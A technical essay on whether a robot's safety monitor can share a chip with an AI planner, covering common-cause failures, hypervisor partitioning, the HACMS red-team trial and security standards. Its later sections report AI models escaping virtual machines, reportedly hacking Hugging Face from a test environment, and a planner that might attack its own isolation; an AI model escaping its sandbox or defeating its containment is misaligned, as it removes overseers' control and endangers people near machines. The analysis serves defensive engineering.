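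A good analysis shows that the developers searched for known kinds of sharing and took measures against what they found. It cannot show that they found all the sharing, and it ends in a judgement about the remaining risk rather than a measured failure rate. A robot's builder cannot see most of the clock and power networks inside a chip, so the builder has to rely on the chip maker's analysis and assumptions of use.

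### The beta factor

IEC 61508 offers a way to put a number on common causes. The *beta factor*, *β*, is the fraction of failures that act as though there were only one unit, however many units the designer has installed. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2023), guidance from an industry group, gives a formula for two units when either one is enough to perform the safety function. If engineers test both units at the same time, the average probability that neither works when needed is

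*P* = ((1 − *β*)*λT*)² / 3 + *βλT* / 2

where *λ* is each unit's rate of dangerous failures that the system does not detect by itself, and *T* is the time between tests. The first term is for separate failures and contains a square because both units have to fail. The second term, for common causes, has no square, so the second unit gives no protection against them.

With invented values of *λ* = 10⁻⁶ per hour and *T* = 10,000 hours, a single unit has an average failure probability of 0.005. Adding a second one gives these results:

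| *β* | Separate failures | Common causes | Improvement over one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 150 times |
| 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 60 times |
| 10% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 times |
| 25% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 4 times |

Engineers usually estimate *β* by scoring a design's protective measures. IEC (2025), a draft of the new Part 6, limits the method to hardware-related common causes and notes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A hypervisor bug is a systematic failure, so a low *β* is no evidence that the hypervisor will keep working.

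The method also fits a planner and its monitor poorly because it assumes redundant units, and the planner is not a backup for the monitor. For the robot, the important figure is the fraction of the planner's hazardous events that also disable the monitor. This fraction resembles *β*, but the scoring tables were not designed to estimate it.

### Duplicated circuits on one chip

Annex E of Part 2 of IEC 61508 covers *on-chip redundancy*, meaning two copies of a digital circuit on one chip. *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012), from the occupational safety institute IFA, describes the rules, which grew out of a German proposal that IFA supported. The copies must be in physically separate blocks a minimum distance apart. Designers must also prevent the power supply from affecting both copies, for instance by giving each block its own supply. Each copy needs diagnostics that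 detect at least 60% of its dangerous failures and respond to heat from chip defects.

A hypervisor can use page tables to divide memory between the monitor and the planner, but it doesn't physically separate their cores, which may sit next to each other and share a power supply.

Annex E accepts an on-chip *β* of up to 25%. Analog Devices calls this high in comparison with the 1%, 5% or 10% in the standard's other tables. Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, argues that the limit should depend on how often the chip fails. A SIL 3 function may have at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If the circuit's failure rate is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a quarter of the failures disable both copies, the result is exactly

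0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

A more reliable circuit could therefore have a higher *β* and still meet the target. Kanekawa concludes that on-chip redundancy could even reach SIL 4. According to the Analog Devices article, it is doubtful that a single chip can exceed SIL 3, and IFA says that safety engineering is conservative and so rules out on-chip redundancy where risks are particularly high. The cautious position is more convincing for a new AI chip, because Kanekawa's calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of *β*, and a new chip has little history to base that estimate on.

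Annex E also leaves out the arrangement closest to a planner and its monitor. According to Analog Devices, it gives no guidance on independence between a circuit and its on-chip diagnostics, or between redundant circuits of different designs.

The next edition may fill part of this gap. exida describes a new Part 2-1 on semiconductors, which takes a new approach to analysing on-chip redundancy. It is over 100 pages long, while the current edition has about 27 pages on semiconductors, spread across its parts. Voting on the new Part 2 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists it as still in development. According to IEC, the old Annex E material has moved to Part 2-1, and new requirements on common-cause failures replace it in Part 2.

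### Why dependence dominates the result

Shared events raise the risk in the same way as faults that cross from the planner to the monitor. Take a planner that issues a hazardous command once in 1,000 hours and a monitor that is unavailable one time in 10,000. Independent failures coincide at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. If one in 1,000 of the events behind those commands also disables the monitor, the rate becomes

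10⁻³ × (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶ per hour

For a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year, this is the difference between one unprotected hazardous command every two years and five or six a year. Making shared events ten times rarer would reduce the higher rate by 82%, while making the monitor ten times more available would reduce it by only 8%.

The shared fraction is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 10,000, the maker would need about 30,000 hazardous commands without a shared event. At one such command per 1,000 hours, that means 30 million hours of operation, or six years for the whole fleet, and the maker will probably replace the planner several times in that period.

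### Heavy AI load as the shared cause

The planner and the monitor can also fail together because the same conditions make both more likely to fail. A crowded aisle is harder for the planner to interpret, and it may also increase the neural networks' workload, which heats the chip.

Imagine that the load is heavy 1% of the time, and that half of the planner's hazardous commands and half of the monitor's unavailable time fall within that 1%. The averages are the same as before, but during heavy load the monitor is unavailable 0.5% of the time. The joint rate is then

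(0.5 × 10⁻³ × 0.005) + (0.5 × 10⁻³ × 0.00005) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is 25 times the rate for independent failures, although neither program has become less reliable on average. An engineer who multiplied the two average failure rates would miss the difference.

Heat can make both partitions fail at once. Many chips lower their clock speed when they get too hot. The warehouse monitor needs 2 ms for calculation and 2 ms for waiting on memory. If the chip halves its clock speed, the calculation takes 4 ms, and the monitor can tolerate memory waits only 3 times longer than normal instead of 4. Heat also shortens a chip's life. Texas Instruments' *Fault Estimation Theory for Silicon Permanent Faults* (2021) describes the breakdown of the thin insulating layer in transistors, a primary wear-out mechanism that speeds up at higher voltage and temperature.

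Voltage can change much faster than temperature. When a graphics processor starts a large calculation, its current rises suddenly and the supply voltage can dip before the regulator responds. Synopsys' *Understanding ISO 26262 for Semiconductors*, which promotes the company's analysis tools, notes that power supply noise and fast switching can cause functional failures. These mechanisms are well understood, but a robot's builder can't predict from them how often a particular planner will trigger them, so the builder should test the monitor while the AI partition switches repeatedly between idle and full load, with the chip at its highest permitted temperature.

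### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*). It combines the IGX Thor computer with safety software and reference designs. The first customer was Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit.

NVIDIA offers the software in two configurations. In the Linux-only configuration, Linux runs the AI and other applications on the main cores. The Linux-plus-QNX configuration adds NVIDIA's hypervisor and a QNX virtual machine for safety-critical functions. NVIDIA says this provides stronger partitioning for functions that need higher safety integrity.

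Both versions also use processors outside the main cores, so even the one with a hypervisor does not rely on partitioning alone. The *Functional Safety Island*, inside the Thor chip, is a redundant set of processors with its own memory, power, clocks and input/output. It runs a real-time operating system. A separate safety microcontroller sits on the circuit board that carries the Thor module.

NVIDIA lists several measures against interference and dependent failures:

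| Measure | What it helps with |
|---|---|
| SMMUs for the main cores and graphics processor | Keeping memory accesses within permitted areas |
| Firewalls on the on-chip network | Blocking forbidden requests to memory and devices |
| A watchdog and hardware context switching for the graphics processor | Dealing with graphics work that runs too long |
| Clock, voltage and temperature monitors | Detecting faults that could affect both partitions |

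The list does not mention a limit on memory traffic, but NVIDIA presents the list as a selection of features. IGX Thor's memory has the same nominal bandwidth as the DGX Spark's, so a builder should ask how the QNX partition avoids the delays measured on that computer.

The island also has a higher hardware rating than the main cores. In a February 2026 brief, NVIDIA describes the Thor chip's protection against random hardware faults as compatible with requirements up to SIL 2, and the island's as compatible with requirements up to SIL 3. Texas Instruments' *Safety Architectural Overview* (2022) gives the same split for its automotive chips. A monitor that needs SIL 3 therefore cannot rely on the main cores alone, even under QNX. NVIDIA suggests pairing the main cores with the island as one way to reach a higher level.

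The island is part of the same piece of silicon as the rest of the chip, although it has its own power and clocks and NVIDIA calls it "maximally independent." Heat from the graphics processor can reach the island, and a crack in the chip could damage both. The external microcontroller avoids these shared causes of failure, though it may still depend on the same battery.

In NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, a reference design that uses cameras mounted around a worksite, AI software on the main processors detects people and vehicles in the camera images. A small program on the island, the Safety Decision Maker, then makes the final decision on whether to stop a robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off some of its onboard safety restrictions.

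For example, a forklift's own sensors may mistake a trailer's walls for obstacles during loading. The island mutes the forklift's onboard safety system when the cameras show nobody in the loading area, and turns it back on if a worker enters. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept.

The design protects the decision from crashes on the main processors, but not from every error there. If the AI fails to detect a worker, the island may receive no warning and leave the forklift's own protection off. NVIDIA's blueprint reduces this risk by combining several camera views, discarding old events and checking for blocked cameras or unfamiliar conditions. When those checks fail, the island restores the onboard protection. A worker the AI misses in clear, familiar conditions could still be in danger.

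### Does the last decision need separate hardware?

Some engineers would accept a monitor in a partition if independent hardware stops the robot whenever the chip malfunctions. They would consider premise 5 stricter than necessary for a warehouse robot, because a shared event may disable both programs as long as it also triggers the brakes.

The numbers can support this. In the earlier calculation, one in 1,000 hazardous events also disabled the monitor. If external voltage, clock and temperature monitors force a stop in 99% of those cases, the rate of unprotected hazardous commands falls to

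10⁻³ × (10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻³) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is close to the figure for independent failures. Analog Devices adds that on-chip diagnostics usually differ in design from the circuits they check, so the two are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. When they do, the cause is often electromagnetic interference, a power fault or overheating, which would probably have affected a separate chip too.

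The argument for separate hardware is that a shared chip can fail from causes nobody anticipated. A 99% figure applies only to the faults the developers considered, and such a chip has many connections that its buyers cannot inspect. Analog Devices reports that some assessors insist on separate chips for power monitors and watchdogs because these are the last line of defence, although IEC 61508 does not require it.

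The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because both need hardware outside the main cores, but they differ over how much it has to do. An external timer can stop the robot if the monitor stops sending signals, but in the fast-clock example the monitor kept sending them and only its calculations were wrong. To catch that error, the external hardware must at least compare the clocks. To catch every wrong calculation, it would have to measure the speed and work out the stopping distance itself, which is the monitor's job.

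The warehouse robot's monitor can reasonably run in a partition if an external watchdog with its own clock and power supply can cut power to the motors, the main cores' hardware rating is high enough for the safety function, and the builder can get the chip maker's dependent failure analysis. Otherwise, the stopping decision belongs on a safety island or a second chip.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

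A forced stop is useful only where stopping is safe. A humanoid robot that loses power may fall on someone, and if a car's whole chip fails on a motorway, nobody is in control unless a driver can take over in time.

Such machines have to be *fail-operational*, meaning they can keep working after a fault, at least for a while. This requires another controller, because a second partition on the failed chip cannot keep the machine working. The other controller's power and sensors must survive the fault, and it must still be able to operate the steering, brakes or joints.

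The second controller can be much simpler than the planner because it doesn't have to finish the journey. Suppose a car needs 10 seconds to slow down and pull over, and the backup fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the backup is working when the main chip fails, the chance that it then fails independently during those 10 seconds is

10⁻⁵ × 10 / 3,600 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸

The larger risk is that the backup has already failed unnoticed, so the car should test it before every journey. A humanoid's backup may need only a few seconds to lower the robot to the ground.

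Standards are beginning to address these machines. UL Solutions' *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024) gives 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of ISO 26262 and lists fail-operational systems among the edition's topics. IEC's draft Part 6 includes a worked example of a two-legged nursing robot with several layers of collision protection, some of which share components.

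## When the AI partition is compromised

Premise 6 is that software in the AI partition cannot deliberately defeat the separation. The other five premises mostly concern accidents, such as a bad pointer, a crowded memory bus or a voltage dip. An attacker who controls the warehouse robot's copy of Linux can search for a request or timing that the hypervisor's developers overlooked, and keep trying until something works.

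### Why a low failure rate does not stop an attacker

Safety engineers estimate how often random hardware faults occur and rely on rigorous development to limit design faults. They expect ordinary operation to trigger the remaining design faults only rarely, but an attacker triggers them deliberately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a billion malformed requests makes the hypervisor give Linux access to the monitor's memory. If a bug in Linux sends one random malformed request an hour, the separation fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is good enough for SIL 4. A hostile program that sends 100,000 such requests a second would get access in less than three hours on average. An attacker who can study the hypervisor's code may need only one request.

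Random faults also tend to affect one robot at a time, whereas an attack that works on one robot will probably work on every robot with the same software. A fleet of 1,000 could therefore lose all its monitors within hours.

### Mistakes, takeovers and deliberate action

A planner can make a mistake on its own, or an outsider can cause one without touching the software, for instance by putting up on a wall a pattern that the neural network misreads. In both cases the planner only issues a bad command, which the monitor can check.

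An outsider who takes over the software in the AI partition, perhaps through the wireless connection or a tampered update, can replace Linux, reprogram the partition's devices and send the hypervisor any request. The simulated attack on the rover changed only one number, so it tested much less than a takeover.

The planner could also try to break the separation without an outside attacker. A neural network that outputs only a speed and a steering angle has no obvious way to do so, because nothing runs its output as a program. The risk is more realistic if the builder adds an AI model that can write and run code, for instance to diagnose faults. *Die VM hält den Agenten nicht auf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a precedent outside robotics, in which OpenAI admitted in July that its own models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment.

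The hypervisor needs to be equally strong whether an outside attacker or the AI model itself controls the partition, because the processor executes instructions the same way regardless of who chose them. Signed updates and network firewalls help keep outsiders out, but they don't protect against a model that the builder installed. The builder has to restrict which programs that model can run and which devices it can reach.

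### What the safety standards leave to security standards

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 calls for communication between safety and cybersecurity teams but leaves the security work to other standards. The main one for cars is ISO/SAE 21434, under which developers identify what an attacker might damage, assess how feasible each attack is and decide how to reduce the risk.

IEC 61508 goes slightly further. Its clauses on security, collected in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, require developers to determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If an attack is foreseeable, the standard recommends, but does not require, that they analyse the threats. If they find any, it likewise recommends that they analyse the system's vulnerabilities and specify security requirements.

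For security guidance, IEC 61508 refers to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. IEC 62443 grades protection by the attacker it has to withstand, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a skilled group with extensive resources. These security levels don't convert to SILs, so a SIL 3 hypervisor may never have been tested against a skilled attacker.

A software component's safety manual must describe any security measures that the supplier took against listed threats. A supplier who took none can apparently still comply. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to ensure cybersecurity.

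Neither safety standard specifically covers a planner that acts against the partitioning that isolates it. An assessor could read "unauthorised action" in IEC 61508 broadly enough to include this, but the clause treats such action as a security threat and gives no method for analysing an AI model's behaviour.

*Common Criteria*, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, addresses separation kernels more directly. Evaluators check a product against a stated set of threats and security functions, at an assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. At the higher levels, they also look for weaknesses that a capable attacker could use. An earlier version of Green Hills Software's aircraft kernel, INTEGRITY-178B, reached EAL6+ in 2008. Like a safety certificate, that result applies only to the version and configuration the evaluators examined.

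### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, when Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive, European law will require robot makers to consider attacks. Van der Zwaan (2026) describes the regulation as extending machine safety to software-driven, autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

Annex III of the EU regulation sets out the essential safety requirements, and two of its points are directly relevant to a shared chip.

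Point 1.1.9 requires makers to identify the software and data that compliance depends on, and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. For the warehouse robot, these would include the monitor's code, its stored braking deceleration and the hypervisor's memory map. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

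Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". A planner acting alone is not a third party, but the same point forbids the machine from changing its own settings or rules where this could be dangerous, including while it learns. A planner that altered the monitor's stopping distance would break that rule, whatever the cause. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space.

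The regulation does not prescribe a hypervisor or any other mechanism. According to IBF Solutions, the standard EN 50742 shows one way to meet both points. It focuses on keeping outside interference from compromising a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions, and does not cover general IT security. Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) note in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* that makers must provide this protection from the design stage onwards. A maker who plans to run the monitor beside Linux therefore has to consider, before choosing the chip, that an attacker may take control of Linux.

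### The HACMS helicopter

The strongest practical evidence for partitioning comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A flight computer controlled the aircraft, and a mission computer communicated with the ground, ran a camera and directed the flight computer.

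DARPA hired a *red team* of professional testers to attack the helicopter's original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour. Klein, Andronick and colleagues add in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the team could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. The attack succeeded even though the helicopter had two separate computers.

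The engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software on the seL4 kernel. They first moved the whole existing system into one virtual machine, which Klein and colleagues say adds no security or reliability by itself. The benefit came from dividing the system and limiting what each part could send to the others. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes two partitions, one holding the security-critical code, including communication with the ground and the flight computer, and the other holding the camera software on Linux.

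For the final test, the researchers gave the red team full control of the camera's Linux system, as well as the code and documentation for the whole design. This gave the team everything an attacker would have after a successful takeover, the situation premise 6 describes.

Cofer and colleagues report two attacks during flight, both of which failed. The first was meant to spread malicious software from an infected maintenance device through the mission computer and disable the camera. The second used rogue camera software and was meant to change the helicopter's route and make it enter simulated forbidden airspace. DARPA had two test pilots on board, and Klein and colleagues say the safety pilot did not touch the controls during the February 2017 flight.

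In its final report, the red team said it had found no breach of isolation in any of the formally verified components it assessed. This is much stronger evidence of isolation than attackers failing to get in from outside, because the trial tested the boundary between partitions directly. Many of the researchers who reported the trial had developed seL4 or the project's other tools, but they quote the red team's conclusion.

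The trial is limited evidence for a robot's safety monitor because flight control stayed on its own computer. That computer ran VxWorks without formal verification, which Cofer and colleagues considered acceptable because the mission computer isolated it from the outside world. The trial showed that a hostile Linux system could not misuse the path to the flight computer, but not that a real-time safety monitor would meet its deadlines with hostile software on the same chip.

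The researchers also excluded jamming of the radio link and assumed that an authorized user's commands were legitimate. The camera could still send false data, so the software receiving that data had to check it, as premise 3 requires of the monitor.

In a later project closer to a learned planner's situation, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its autonomy software, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation connected to real hardware. The mission showed that existing autonomy software can work inside such a partition, but it did not test resistance to attack.

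### A flaw in certified software

In August 2021 BlackBerry disclosed that many QNX products contained a flaw, known as BadAlloc (CVE-2021-22156), in a standard library function that allocates memory. An attacker could exploit the flaw to crash an affected device or run any code on it.

CISA's *BadAlloc Vulnerability Affecting BlackBerry QNX RTOS* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists QNX OS for Safety 1.0 and 1.0.1 among the affected products. It also lists operating systems for cars and medical devices, and the Neutrino Secure Kernel. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw at the time. An attacker needed some control over the values a program passed to the function, so the danger varied by device.

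BadAlloc is evidence that software developed rigorously for safety can still contain an exploitable flaw. The flaw was in a library that programs used, so it does not show that a guest could escape from a QNX hypervisor.

A similar flaw could let an attacker reach the warehouse robot's monitor without breaking the hypervisor. Suppose the monitor allocated memory for each message based on a length the planner supplied. A malicious length might trigger a bug in the monitor's library, and the hypervisor would allow the message because the channel is legitimate. The monitor's developers can avoid this by giving every command the same small size and allocating the memory once, at start-up.

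### Escapes from virtual machines

Attackers have recently had more success against the virtual machines that developers and cloud companies use. Many of these rely on KVM, a part of the Linux kernel that turns Linux into a hypervisor, and on QEMU, a program that imitates devices for the guest.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which the security company gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber complete control of a virtual machine and told it to read a file on the host computer. Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first only crashed the host. The model escaped again after the tester updated the host's kernel, and a third time after he rebuilt QEMU and its networking library from the newest code. It used several previously unreported flaws in the last escape.

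The same model could crash a computer running Firecracker, a smaller virtualization program from Amazon, but could not escape from it. That result supported the case for less code. But in October, researchers disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the host's Linux kernel. Blanco's *PwnEscape* (2026) reports that the flaw exposed host memory in the production systems of the cloud company Vercel and gave a researcher full control of a host in his own laboratory. By 8 November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) had reported that an attack using the same flaw escaped from Firecracker and gained full control of the host.

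Firecracker is small, but it still relies on the Linux kernel beneath it. Bao has no host kernel, and a static design that assigns each device to one guest avoids much of the shared device and network code. The escapes therefore don't show that an attacker could break Bao, PikeOS or seL4, but they are directly relevant to a robot maker who uses KVM, or who uses Xen with a privileged Linux virtual machine that operates devices for both partitions.

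Writing virtual machine software in a language that prevents common memory errors also does not fully protect the host. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a flaw in one such program, already in production use, that let a malicious guest corrupt the host's memory. The paper says it would be easy to crash the host this way, but the model did not manage to build a working escape.

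### AI makes attacks on Linux cheaper

A hypervisor protects the monitor even if an attacker controls Linux, so a flaw in Linux alone does not break premise 6. But such a flaw makes it easier for an attacker to reach a position from which they can try to break that protection.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one automated search in November 2026, an AI system found and validated 948 flaws through which an ordinary program could gain full control of Linux. The system also generated patches for them, and the run cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and says the agents built working attacks for all of them.

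An average of $1,280 is very little compared with the value of a robot fleet, so a safety case that treats an attacker taking control of Linux as a remote possibility is hard to defend. HACMS made the more cautious assumption that the attacker already has full control of the guest and the rest of the system must withstand the attack.

The same tools also help defenders. OpenAI's system produced patches as well as attacks, and TechSpot reports that AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent Linux releases. Most of the documented vulnerabilities are low-priority or affect obsolete parts of the kernel. A hypervisor's maker should use the same methods before an attacker does, because the product may stay in service for many years.

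### Attacks that need no software bug

An attacker can delay the monitor without breaking into its partition, by generating the heaviest possible memory traffic on purpose. On a Raspberry Pi 5, such traffic slowed one program by a factor of 88. If the warehouse monitor's 2 ms of memory waits became 88 times longer, a scan would take

2 + 88 × 2 = 178 ms

and the watchdog would stop the robot long before the monitor finished. Tests with the normal planner do not cover this load, so the robot needs an enforced limit on memory traffic that the AI partition cannot change.

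The watchdog keeps the robot safe, but the attacker can stop the robot each time it restarts. If the maker responds by lengthening the watchdog's timeout, the robot can move for longer without a working monitor during an attack. A better response would be to keep the robot stopped until a technician has checked the AI partition.

*Memory disturbance errors* threaten premise 1 in a different way. Since 2014, researchers have shown that intensive use of some memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells, and in 2016 a research team used this effect to change one virtual machine's data from another. Page tables cannot prevent this, because they control which addresses a program can access and the attacking program accesses only its own. A formal proof of the kernel does not help either if it assumes that memory keeps the values written to it.

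Memory makers have added countermeasures, and error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around these protections. The hypervisor can leave unused memory between the partitions if its developers know how the chip arranges its cells, which is often hard to find out. The monitor's most important data is safest on a different chip, in memory the AI partition cannot use.

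*Timing side channels* leak information through small differences in how long operations take. Klein and colleagues say that the seL4 confidentiality proof does not cover them. Since 2018, researchers have also shown that flaws in many processors can reveal data across protection boundaries. Such attacks are not always practical. In Trail of Bits' test, the AI model tried to read host memory through hardware flaws, but the results were too unreliable to use, even though the tester had switched off the usual protections.

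A leak does less direct harm to the monitor than to a bank's server, because data such as the distance to an obstacle is not secret. A leak is more serious if the safety partition holds a key that authenticates brake commands or software updates, because an attacker with the key could send messages that other hardware accepts as genuine. Leaked timing information could also help the attacker slow memory access when the monitor needs it.

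### How much smaller code and proofs help

TechSpot gives the size of the Linux source as about 40 million lines, so the 948 flaws from OpenAI's search amount to roughly one per 42,000 lines. At the same density, the Bao hypervisor's 8,400 lines would contain about 0.2 such flaws, and Xen's 67,000 lines about 1.6.

The comparison is rough because one search probably did not find every flaw, and much of Linux consists of drivers that differ greatly from a hypervisor. A hypervisor also constantly handles requests from a hostile guest, so the guest may be able to reach a larger share of its flaws. The calculation still supports the argument for small code, provided that the count includes firmware, shared drivers and any host kernel. The Firecracker escape, for example, came through code outside Firecracker itself.

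Within its assumptions, a proof holds against attackers as well as accidents, and HACMS provides evidence that real systems can benefit from such proofs. Klein and colleagues also proved that seL4's start-up program sets the permissions correctly, though only for a precise model of that program. They say that even this goes beyond the formal proof that Common Criteria requires at EAL7.

Attackers can still look for weaknesses that the kernel's proof doesn't cover, such as devices without an IOMMU, firmware mistakes, bit flips and timing effects. These depend heavily on the chip, so when a robot maker moves a proved kernel to a new AI processor, only part of the evidence still applies.

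### Patching certified software

Security engineers want to repair known flaws quickly, while safety engineers prefer to keep the version that an assessor has examined. Trail of Bits now considers a rapidly updated Linux distribution a requirement, but Cofer and colleagues note that certification can make embedded software difficult to patch.

Partitioning eases this conflict for Linux. If no safety claim depends on the AI partition, the maker can repair it at once without changing the monitor or the hypervisor. The conflict remains for everything the monitor relies on:

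| Where the flaw is | What the robot's maker has to do |
|---|---|
| Linux or the planner | Install the patch, and repeat timing tests if no enforced limit bounds the memory traffic |
| The monitor | Analyse the change and reassess the affected safety functions |
| The hypervisor | Get a corrected version that the certificate covers, then repeat the integration tests |
| Chip firmware | Get the chip maker's correction and check its effect on memory protection, start-up and timing |

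Suppose an attacker learns of a hypervisor flaw and the corrected version needs three months of assessment. During that time, the maker can leave the fleet vulnerable, install the unassessed patch or restrict the robots. Restrictions may be practical in a warehouse, where the operator can disconnect the wireless link, lower the robots' speed or keep people out of their area, but they are much harder to apply to cars on public roads.

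Even a finished patch may not reach every machine. CISA warned that installing an update could mean taking a device out of service or sending it away to have its memory physically replaced. BlackBerry also could not identify all the users of its affected software, according to ASIS International's *BlackBerry Finally Announces BadAlloc Vulnerability in QNX Devices*. A robot maker should therefore record which hypervisor, libraries and firmware each robot contains, and design a secure way to update them before selling the first robot.

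### Hardware the AI partition cannot reach

If the hypervisor fails, an external microcontroller or a safety island can still stop the robot, but only if the attacker cannot control that hardware too. The attack on the original Little Bird showed that separate hardware is not enough by itself.

Suppose the warehouse robot's external microcontroller can cut power to the motors, but it receives software updates from Linux. An attacker who controls Linux could install a version that never cuts the power. The same problem arises if Linux can change the microcontroller's timeout, hold it in reset or imitate the monitor's regular signal.

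The builder can prevent this by limiting the connection between the main chip and the microcontroller. The microcontroller accepts a short signal from the monitor and can command the motors to stop. No command from the main chip can release that stop or change the microcontroller's settings. A technician updates the microcontroller's software through a connector that has no link to the main chip, and the microcontroller checks the update's signature before installing it.

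Even then, an attacker who breaks the hypervisor could take over the monitor and keep sending the signal while driving the robot towards a person. As in the fast-clock example, the microcontroller could prevent a collision only if it measured speed and distance itself.
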